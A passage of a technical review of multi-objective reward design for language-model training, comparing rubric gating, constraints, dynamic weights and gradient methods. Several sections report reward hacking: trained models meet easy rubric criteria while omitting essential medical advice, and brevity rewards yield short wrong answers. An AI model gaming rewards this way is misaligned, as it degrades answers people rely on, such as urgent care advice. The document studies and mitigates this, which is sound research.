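- **It depends on counting per token.** With the brevity reward, the larger model moved 4.18 per token, compared with 1.01 for correctness. But a nine-token guess moves only about 38 in total, while a correct response of 300 tokens would move about 300. Comparing whole responses would reverse the choice.
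- **The measurements vary.** Two values for the same correctness reward on the larger model were 1.01 and 0.52. The value for negative answers was 1.46, not far above the higher of the two.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't prove that a reward matches the designer's preferences. They also assume that at least one reward has no rare shortcut and that one reward should take priority. A designer who already knows that correctness matters most can skip the selection and use the gate directly.

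### When easy criteria make up for a missed essential one

Some tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single correct answer for a program to check. For these tasks, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks one by one. The usual reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights.

When the scores for separate criteria are added together, a response can make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting several easy ones. For example, if ten criteria have equal weight, a response that leaves out the advice to call an ambulance loses a tenth of the reward but can gain a fifth by including two harmless reminders that each meet a criterion.

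*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, but deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. The judge agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other.

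Training on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote that a baby had a fever, the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, each covering one part of a consultation. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets all the criteria in that group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric still adds the groups' rewards together.

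Grouping criteria changes how much each improvement adds to the reward. Suppose a group has two easy criteria, each met 90% of the time, and an essential one met 10% of the time, all independently. A small rise in the chance of meeting the essential criterion increases the group's expected reward by $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ times that rise. The same rise for an easy criterion increases it by only $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ times the rise. In an equally weighted sum, both improvements would add the same amount.

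| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, partial credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
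| ProRubric, one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Tripling the weights of critical criteria didn't help, but grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is good evidence that adding the criteria together caused part of the damage. An all-or-nothing rule may not be necessary, since partial credit for a whole group and a single overall score worked about as well.

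None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its original level. ProRubric still adds rewards across groups, and its responses were about three times as long as the untrained model's. An earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attributed reward hacking to rubrics that leave out important failures. That may explain some of the remaining loss, because even a strict gate can't penalise a mistake that no criterion covers.

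Fine-tuning on existing answers, each the best of six by rubric score, reached an appropriateness of 66.3 with coverage similar to ProRubric's, but lowered scores on two knowledge tests. Adding criteria reduced appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

### How strict should a gate be?

A strict gate can do harm when the judge of the primary criterion makes mistakes. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, record which criteria depend on others. For example, credit for using evidence should depend on having the facts right. Their method, GEAR, reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite is doubtful:

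$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_j \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, $j$ runs over the prerequisites of $i$, and $\hat q_j$ is the adjusted score of prerequisite $j$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the fraction of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Suppose a response scores 0.9 for using evidence and 0.3 for its prerequisite, factual accuracy, and $\lambda_{ji} = 0.2$. The credit for evidence falls to $0.9 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2) \approx 0.40$, whereas a strict gate would reduce it to zero.

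Lv and colleagues compared the methods on medical conversations, long-form writing and legal reasoning. The table gives the average score over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Weighted sum | Strict gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The strict gate did worse than no gate. It removed all the credit that depended on failed prerequisites, but in human-labelled cases it kept only 23% of the credit that responses deserved, while GEAR kept 65%. The strict gate in this study therefore seems to have been unusually severe, and a more lenient one might have done better.

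For checkable answers, however, *H$^2$R* found its strict gate more accurate than its soft one. The difference makes sense if a stricter gate needs a more reliable judge. A program that compares a number with the known answer rarely closes the gate by mistake, but a language model judging factual accuracy may do so often.

Other designs put the gate in different places. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives a whole category a penalty score if a response violates one strict criterion in it. It then adds the category scores, so a good score in one category can still offset a failure in another. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows less offsetting, because it cuts the entire reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

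Models trained with the gate scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 visual benchmarks than models trained with rewards for checkable final answers. The method also changed how the judge scored responses and how those scores were rescaled, so the gate's own contribution is unknown.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out about 30% or 50% of the criteria at random instead of using gates, dropping the same ones for every response in a group. This reduced reward hacking on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters without lowering their scores on the training subject, whereas changing the weights did worse than the ordinary sum. Li and colleagues adapted the idea by dropping a single easy reward, for brevity, from half of the groups. That reward still shaped training in the other half, and accuracy still fell to about half of the correctness-only level or less.

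### When the primary reward is rarely earned

A gated reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every response in a group fails the primary task. With eight attempts per problem and a 1% success rate, this happens in about 92% of groups. Strictly grouping rubric criteria can cause the same problem. When ProRubric put all its criteria in one group, about two thirds of the sets of sampled responses received identical rewards, and coverage fell.

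Giving the secondary reward only to correct answers loses no learning signal compared with training on correctness alone, which also gives every failed response zero. It can add signal, because correct answers in a group may differ in length and so receive different rewards. But it withholds the secondary reward from failed responses, where that reward could have guided the model towards its first correct answer.

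*VeriGate* (2026) addresses this by using a model's scores for individual reasoning steps only when the answer checker can't distinguish the responses in a group. The choice of secondary reward matters in these groups because the main reward doesn't counteract it. Rewarding sound reasoning steps might lead the model to a correct answer, but rewarding brevity would teach it to give shorter wrong answers.

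## Do constraints, changing weights or gradient methods beat a fixed weighted sum?

Gating changes what earns a reward, but the designer must still choose the bonus size in advance. Other methods set the balance during training by enforcing a minimum on one objective, adjusting the weights as the scores change, or recombining the objectives' gradients at every step. Such a method could beat a fixed weighted sum by reaching a Pareto-optimal policy that no fixed weights would find, or by finding good weights with less trial and error. A comparison with a single arbitrary set of weights doesn't show which benefit a method provides, so it matters how carefully each study tuned the fixed sum.

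### A minimum instead of an exchange rate

A constraint states a preference in terms of results. For example, the mining company might want as much copper as possible, provided that the truck averages at least 3 kilos of zinc per trip. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward can rank all policies by a goal like this. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes it as an ordinary decision process with extra cost functions and a limit on the long-run average of each.

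With a minimum of $b$ on the second objective, the problem is to maximise $V_1^\pi$ subject to $V_2^\pi \ge b$. The standard approach combines the two parts into one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_1^\pi + \lambda\,(V_2^\pi - b), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Imagine an opponent who picks the multiplier $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy misses the minimum, the bracket is negative and the opponent can push $L$ down without limit. If the policy meets the minimum, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $V_1^\pi$. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the solution to the constrained problem. If the set of achievable values is convex and some policy exceeds the minimum, the order of the two choices doesn't matter:

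$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

On the right-hand side, the policy is chosen for a given $\lambda$. Since $-\lambda b$ is the same for every policy, this means maximising $V_1^\pi + \lambda V_2^\pi$, a weighted sum with weights of 1 and $\lambda$. The multiplier is therefore a weight that training finds for itself. After each policy update, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the second objective is below its minimum and lowers it otherwise:

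$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(b - V_2^\pi)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size.

The mining company's best policy sends the truck north on 70% of trips and south on 30%, for an average of 7 kilos of copper and 3 of zinc. With the matching multiplier of 1 as the weight, this mixture only scores the same as always going to either outer site, like the earlier coin toss. At any other weight, the truck goes to the same site every time.

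This also makes training unstable. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier rises by 0.15 whenever the truck goes north and falls by 0.35 whenever it goes south, so it keeps crossing 1 and the truck keeps switching sites. Over many updates the truck goes north 70% of the time. The average policy is therefore correct, but the final policy sends the truck to just one site. Agnihotri notes that such methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly.

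If the truck can't randomise, the best policy that meets the minimum is to visit the middle site, which yields 4 kilos of each mineral. No multiplier makes that site the best choice, because no weighted sum does. The left side of the equation is then 4 and the right side is 7.

A KL penalty removes the ties when the policy class is unrestricted, because each value of $\lambda$ then has exactly one best policy. A fixed weighted sum that used the final $\lambda$ from the start would then have the same optimum as the constrained problem. The constraint therefore can't produce a policy that a fixed sum couldn't, but it lets the designer specify the result they need and have the algorithm find the weight.

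### Helpfulness with a minimum of harmlessness

A constraint suits helpfulness and harmlessness because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request may do harm. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximised helpfulness while using a multiplier to keep harm below a limit.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies constraints when learning from a fixed dataset of response pairs, in which people or reward models have marked the better response on each objective. The method, MOPO, maximises the chance that a response beats an alternative on the primary objective, with a KL penalty and a minimum for each secondary objective. With one secondary objective and a given multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy follows the earlier formula for a KL penalty. The reward in that formula is a weighted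 sum of a response's chances of winning on the two objectives, with weight 1 on the primary and $\lambda$ on the secondary.

Agnihotri and colleagues motivate constraints with two toy problems in which they report that training on a weighted sum misses much of the Pareto front. In both, the answer is a number $y$ between 0 and 1. In one problem, ignoring terms that don't depend on $y$, the rewards are $\sqrt{y} - y$ and $-y^2$. Both curves bend downwards, so any weighted sum of them has a single peak. The peak moves smoothly from $y = 0.25$ to $y = 0$ as weight shifts from the first reward to the second, so each Pareto-optimal answer is the peak for some weight. A constraint therefore has no geometric advantage in this problem.

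In the other problem, both curves bend upwards, so a weighted sum always picks $y = 0$ or $y = 1$, while a constraint can select answers in between. But choosing randomly between 0 and 1 does better on average than those answers. For a prompt with $x = 0$, the answer $y = 0.5$ scores (0.25, −0.41), whereas choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability averages (0.50, −0.35).

The method's results on real language models are more impressive. The table gives helpfulness and harmlessness scores from reward models, averaged over five runs. MODPO is a version of DPO that trains on a weighted sum, and PARM takes the user's preferred weights as an input.

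| Starting model | MODPO | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.29 / 0.26 |
| OpenChat-v3.5 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.43 / 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.53 / 0.51 |

MOPO beat the weighted sum on both rewards for every model, although PARM did slightly better than MOPO on Mistral. The comparison was fair to the weighted sum in one respect, since the researchers tried several weightings and reported the best.

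But a better balance between the rewards can't explain these gains. If both methods had fully solved the same problem with the same KL penalty, neither could beat the other on both rewards without moving further from the reference model. MOPO regularly replaces the reference model with a recent version of the policy, which could let it move further. A clearer test of the constraint would also update the reference model for the weighted sum.

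MOPO's minimums can also fall during training. Agnihotri and colleagues say that suitable minimums are unknown in practice, so the algorithm regularly resets each one to a fraction of what a recent policy achieved. If that fraction were 0.9 and a score fell to its latest minimum five times in a row, the score would end at 59% of its original level. The moving minimum guards against sudden losses, but it does not guarantee a level that the designer chose.

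A separate test set actual limits, a minimum and a maximum, on the average response length. The average stayed within this range in every case, though individual responses could still fall outside it.

Nor does a constraint prevent reward hacking, as the failure of Li and colleagues' constrained training showed.

### Weights that follow the model's progress

A model learns some rewards, such as brevity, much faster than others, so methods with changing weights are meant to shift effort towards the rewards that still need improvement. Lu and colleagues propose two such methods in their paper on dynamic reward weighting.

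One method keeps the designer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front found so far. This leaves the balance between the rewards unchanged and only makes some updates larger than others. In standard GRPO it shouldn't even change the size of the updates, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any multiplier shared by all responses. The published GRPO results still differ from those with fixed weights by up to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy and 82 tokens of length, better on some measures and worse on others. Differences of that size are therefore probably mostly due to chance.

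The other method does change the balance. At each step it computes the gradient of every objective and updates the weights by

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}, \qquad I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k,$$

where $J_i$ is the expected reward on objective $i$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ controls how fast the weights move. An objective gains weight if its own gradient is large or if improving it also improves the others. With gradients of (2, 0) and (0, 1), the values of $I$ are 4 and 1. If $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, weights of 0.5 each become about 0.57 and 0.43.

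The formula comes from finding the weights that would make the next small step raise the unweighted total of all the objectives the most. The method therefore still chooses an exchange rate, because it values one point of each objective equally and changes the weights only to raise that total faster. Lu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart the weights can drift, which prevents any weight from reaching zero but doesn't show whether the final policy is optimal.

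They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clear step-by-step reasoning. The weight on brevity soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy. They compared the method with three fixed weightings, of which the table shows the equal one. Each cell gives accuracy, average length in tokens and clarity. REINFORCE and RLOO are other policy-gradient algorithms. The last column comes from the multiplier experiment, which used different training settings, including a constant learning rate.

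| Algorithm | Equal weights, same settings | Gradient-based weights | Equal weights, other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.0 / 861 / 96.0 | 83.6 / 650 / 98.0 | 83.2 / 687 / 93.5 |
| REINFORCE | 76.0 / 1,336 / 85.0 | 80.2 / 1,202 / 86.8 | 79.8 / 872 / 99.4 |
| RLOO | 82.0 / 847 / 93.7 | 82.0 / 701 / 98.0 | 82.0 / 720 / 94.0 |

Under the same settings, the changing weights did at least as well as equal weights on every measure. But keeping the weights equal and using other settings shortened responses by 127 to 464 tokens, compared with 134 to 211 tokens from switching to the changing weights. With REINFORCE, equal weights under the other settings gave much shorter and clearer answers than the changing weights did, at almost the same accuracy. So the fixed sum seems to have been poorly tuned in the main comparison.

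Lu and colleagues also report that the gains were small on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two models whose shorter answers were consistently less accurate. So the method seems to help most when a model can improve on every objective at once, and least when improving on one makes another worse.

### Cheaper signals of progress

Computing a separate gradient for each reward is expensive in a large model. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, use only the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each reward across the batch. The weight of reward $k$ is

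$$w_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}, \qquad \text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k},$$

where CV stands for the coefficient of variation. For a reward of 0 or 1 that the model earns with probability $p$, it equals $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. A reward earned 10% of the time therefore gets nine times the weight of one earned 90% of the time. This helps if the rare reward is for a hard skill, but the same rule would also give a large weight to a rarely triggered flaw in a grader.

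The designer can still set priorities by multiplying these weights by fixed ones. However, adding a constant to a reward changes its weight, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If a reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, adding 3 to every score cuts its coefficient of variation from 1 to 0.25, even though the responses keep the same ranking. The method has to add such a constant to rewards that can be negative.

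They tested the method on tool calls and Reddit post summaries, with two rewards for each. They added it to GRPO and to GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, and tried Lu and colleagues' gradient-based weights.

| Method | Tool calls, 1.5 billion parameters (%) | Tool calls, 3 billion (%) | Summaries (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.25 | 34.57 | 14.69 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 32.55 | 36.27 | 18.20 |
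| GRPO, gradient-based weights | 33.41 | 35.60 | 18.76 |
| GRPO, SAW | 33.53 | 36.35 | 18.80 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 33.82 | 35.58 | 18.80 |
| GDPO, gradient-based weights | 33.93 | 36.43 | 18.94 |
| GDPO, SAW | 34.02 | 36.62 | 19.07 |

SAW beat equal weights in all six comparisons, but its lead in tool calling was only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. Each score is an average of four evaluations of the same trained model, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. Equal weights were also the only fixed weighting tested. In the tool-calling task, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and after that SAW mainly sped up learning of the format. A larger fixed weight on format might have done the same.

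The difference in training time is clearer. SAW lengthened each training step by less than 3%, while the gradient-based weights lengthened it by 159% to 189%. Lu and colleagues had found that their method reached its best results in 12% fewer GRPO steps, which would not make up for steps that take more than twice as long. Their own overhead may have been smaller, because they saved some computation by using gradients from only the middle layers.

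Other methods use different signals to set the weights. *DRBO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) raises the weights of the metrics on which the model performs worst. The paper reports better overall and more balanced results when a model writes answers with citations or talks to online shoppers. *DVAO* (2026) adapts the weights to each reward's variance. *Focal Reward* (2026) estimates how close the model is to fully meeting each criterion in a rubric and shifts weight accordingly. It beat the best fixed rule tested for combining criteria in all 18 comparisons, across three model sizes and six benchmarks. A result this consistent is hard to attribute to chance, though testing several fixed rules isn't the same as tuning the weights of one.

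### Steps that improve every objective

Gradient methods change the direction of each update instead of the reward. Suppose two objectives have gradients $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Adding them gives (2, 1). A small step changes each objective in proportion to the inner product of the step with that objective's gradient, so this step raises the first objective by 6 units and lowers the second by 1. The second objective gets worse because the two gradients conflict and the first is larger.

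The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) instead looks for the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{c}\ \Big\|\sum_i c_i\, g_i\Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } c_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i c_i = 1.$$

If this vector $d$ isn't zero, a small step along it improves every objective, because $d$ has a positive inner product with every gradient. If its inner product with some gradient $g_i$ were zero or negative, moving $d$ slightly towards $g_i$ would make it shorter, which contradicts the choice of $d$.

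PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, compares the gradients in pairs. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ have a negative inner product, it removes the part of $g_i$ that points against $g_j$:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j.$$

It does the same for the other gradient and adds the results. In the example, the first gradient becomes (1.5, 1.5) and the second becomes (0, 1).

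| Method | Step | Effect on first objective | Effect on second objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | 6 | −1 |
| PCGrad | (1.5, 2.5) | 4.5 | 1 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | 0.53 | 0.53 |

MGDA and PCGrad also use weighted sums of the original gradients, but their weights depend on the current gradients. In this example, the weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are about 0.29 and 0.71 for MGDA, and 0.35 and 0.65 for PCGrad. Ding and colleagues found that the gradients for mathematics and question answering, measured across the whole model, were almost at right angles. PCGrad changes such gradients very little.

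MGDA stops when no direction improves every objective. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, call such a point Pareto-stationary and note that this is necessary for Pareto optimality. It is not sufficient, because gradients describe only small steps. A model at a local peak of both rewards is Pareto-stationary even if a very different model would score higher on both. Training on a fixed weighted sum stops only where the weighted gradients cancel. Those points are Pareto-stationary too, so the guarantee gives MGDA no advantage over a fixed weighted sum.

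MGDA can still stop at policies that training on a fixed weighted sum would move away from. In the earlier truck example with a single adjustable number $u$, the gradients for copper and zinc always oppose each other, so both MGDA and PCGrad stay at the starting policy, whatever trade-off the designer prefers. Starting at $u = 0.5$ gives the balanced yield of (2.5, 2.5), which is not optimal for any fixed weights, and starting at $u = 0.9$ gives (8.1, 0.1).

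### A tuned sum is hard to beat

Many papers on specialised optimisers such as MGDA and PCGrad reported large gains over a plain sum. Two studies in 2022 tried to reproduce those gains, mostly in supervised learning. In one, Kurin and colleagues trained with a plain, equally weighted sum and the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping early and penalising large parameters. No specialised method consistently beat it. Their tests included reinforcement learning, where they also rescaled the rewards of different tasks. They argue that specialised optimisers work partly by preventing overfitting, which simpler techniques do with less computation. The plain sum needs one gradient computation per update, while most specialised methods need one for each task.

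Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights as well. They trained models to translate English into French and one other language, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. They tuned the learning rate for every method and trained them all for the same number of steps. With Chinese or German as the second language, the results of each specialised method fell on the trade-off curve produced by the fixed weights. In most runs with Chinese, the specialised methods' weights barely changed during training.

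The result was more striking for Romanian, because it had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. There was no trade-off curve on the test data, because a fixed split of about 30/70 did better on both languages than anything else the researchers tried. That split was therefore a shared optimum among these models. The specialised methods used nearly equal weights and did much worse.

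Xin and colleagues also explain how a weak baseline can go unnoticed. Researchers often try only three widely spaced learning rates. Shifting those three values slightly changed the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. Repeating runs with different seeds therefore doesn't rule out that a new method looks better only because the old one was badly tuned. The extra computation may also be more useful in a larger model. A network four times as deep trained faster on a fixed sum than the original network did with MGDA, and its results improved on both languages.

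*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) was more favourable to the specialised methods. Gama and Grassi argue that the earlier tests were too easy, because most specialised methods settle on nearly equal weights when two tasks are alike. They therefore chose harder problems, and they tuned the learning rate for every method. They also retrained from scratch with the weights fixed at the values a specialised method had reached by the end of training. The table shows the percentage by which the joint models' results were above or below those of models trained on one task.

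| Problem | Equal weights | Copied fixed weights | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits, 2 tasks | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Street scenes, 3 tasks | −5.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Properties of molecules, 11 tasks | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

The specialised methods clearly beat equal weights, and the gap was widest where the tasks' gradients were least aligned. But well-chosen fixed weights came close to the best specialised method on all three problems. This fits Xin and colleagues' finding that specialised methods reach trade-offs that a fixed sum can also reach. For the molecules, no method came near the single-task models, so none found a shared optimum.

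The specialised methods do save the work of finding the weights. Balancing eleven tasks by trying nine values for each of the ten weight ratios would take almost 3.5 billion training runs. The copied weights existed only because a specialised method had already found them, and they were less reliable. When they came from a run at another learning rate, the results on molecules ranged from about −50% to −95%. Gama and Grassi did not test reinforcement learning or language models.

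### Gradient methods for language models

A method that compares a large language model's gradients has to handle billions of numbers for each objective. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids this by applying MGDA's idea to advantages. Its method, PAMA, first sets negative advantages to zero. It then chooses the weights that bring the weighted average of a response's advantages as close to zero as possible. Since no advantage is negative, the resulting average is always the smallest advantage.

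A response with advantages of 2 and 0.5 thus counts as 0.5, and one with advantages of 2 and −1 counts as zero. If the algorithm applies this rule to each response separately, the model learns only from responses that are better than usual on every reward. Suppose three equally likely responses have advantages of (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−2, −2). Shifting probability from the third response equally to the other two would improve both rewards. A plain sum would produce this shift, but the rule gives all three responses zero. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but only of the modified objective, which leaves out negative advantages.

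In the first PAMA experiment, GPT-2 (125 million parameters) wrote film reviews with separate rewards for positive sentiment and length. Over eight runs, PAMA scored higher on both rewards than a fixed weighted sum, while a faster version of MGDA had no advantage over the sum. This is modest evidence, because the two rewards hardly conflict and the comparison used only one fixed weighting. RACO (2026) applies the gradient approach to pairs of better and worse responses, so it doesn't need reward models.

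In Lu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, models trained with PAMA solved 34% to 38% of the problems, compared with 76% to 84% for the fixed weighted sums. Lu and colleagues wrote their own version of PAMA because the code wasn't public, and the gap is so large that their version may not have worked as intended. The method itself could also be the cause, since it rewards a response only if it is both more accurate and shorter than usual, so a long correct solution earns nothing.
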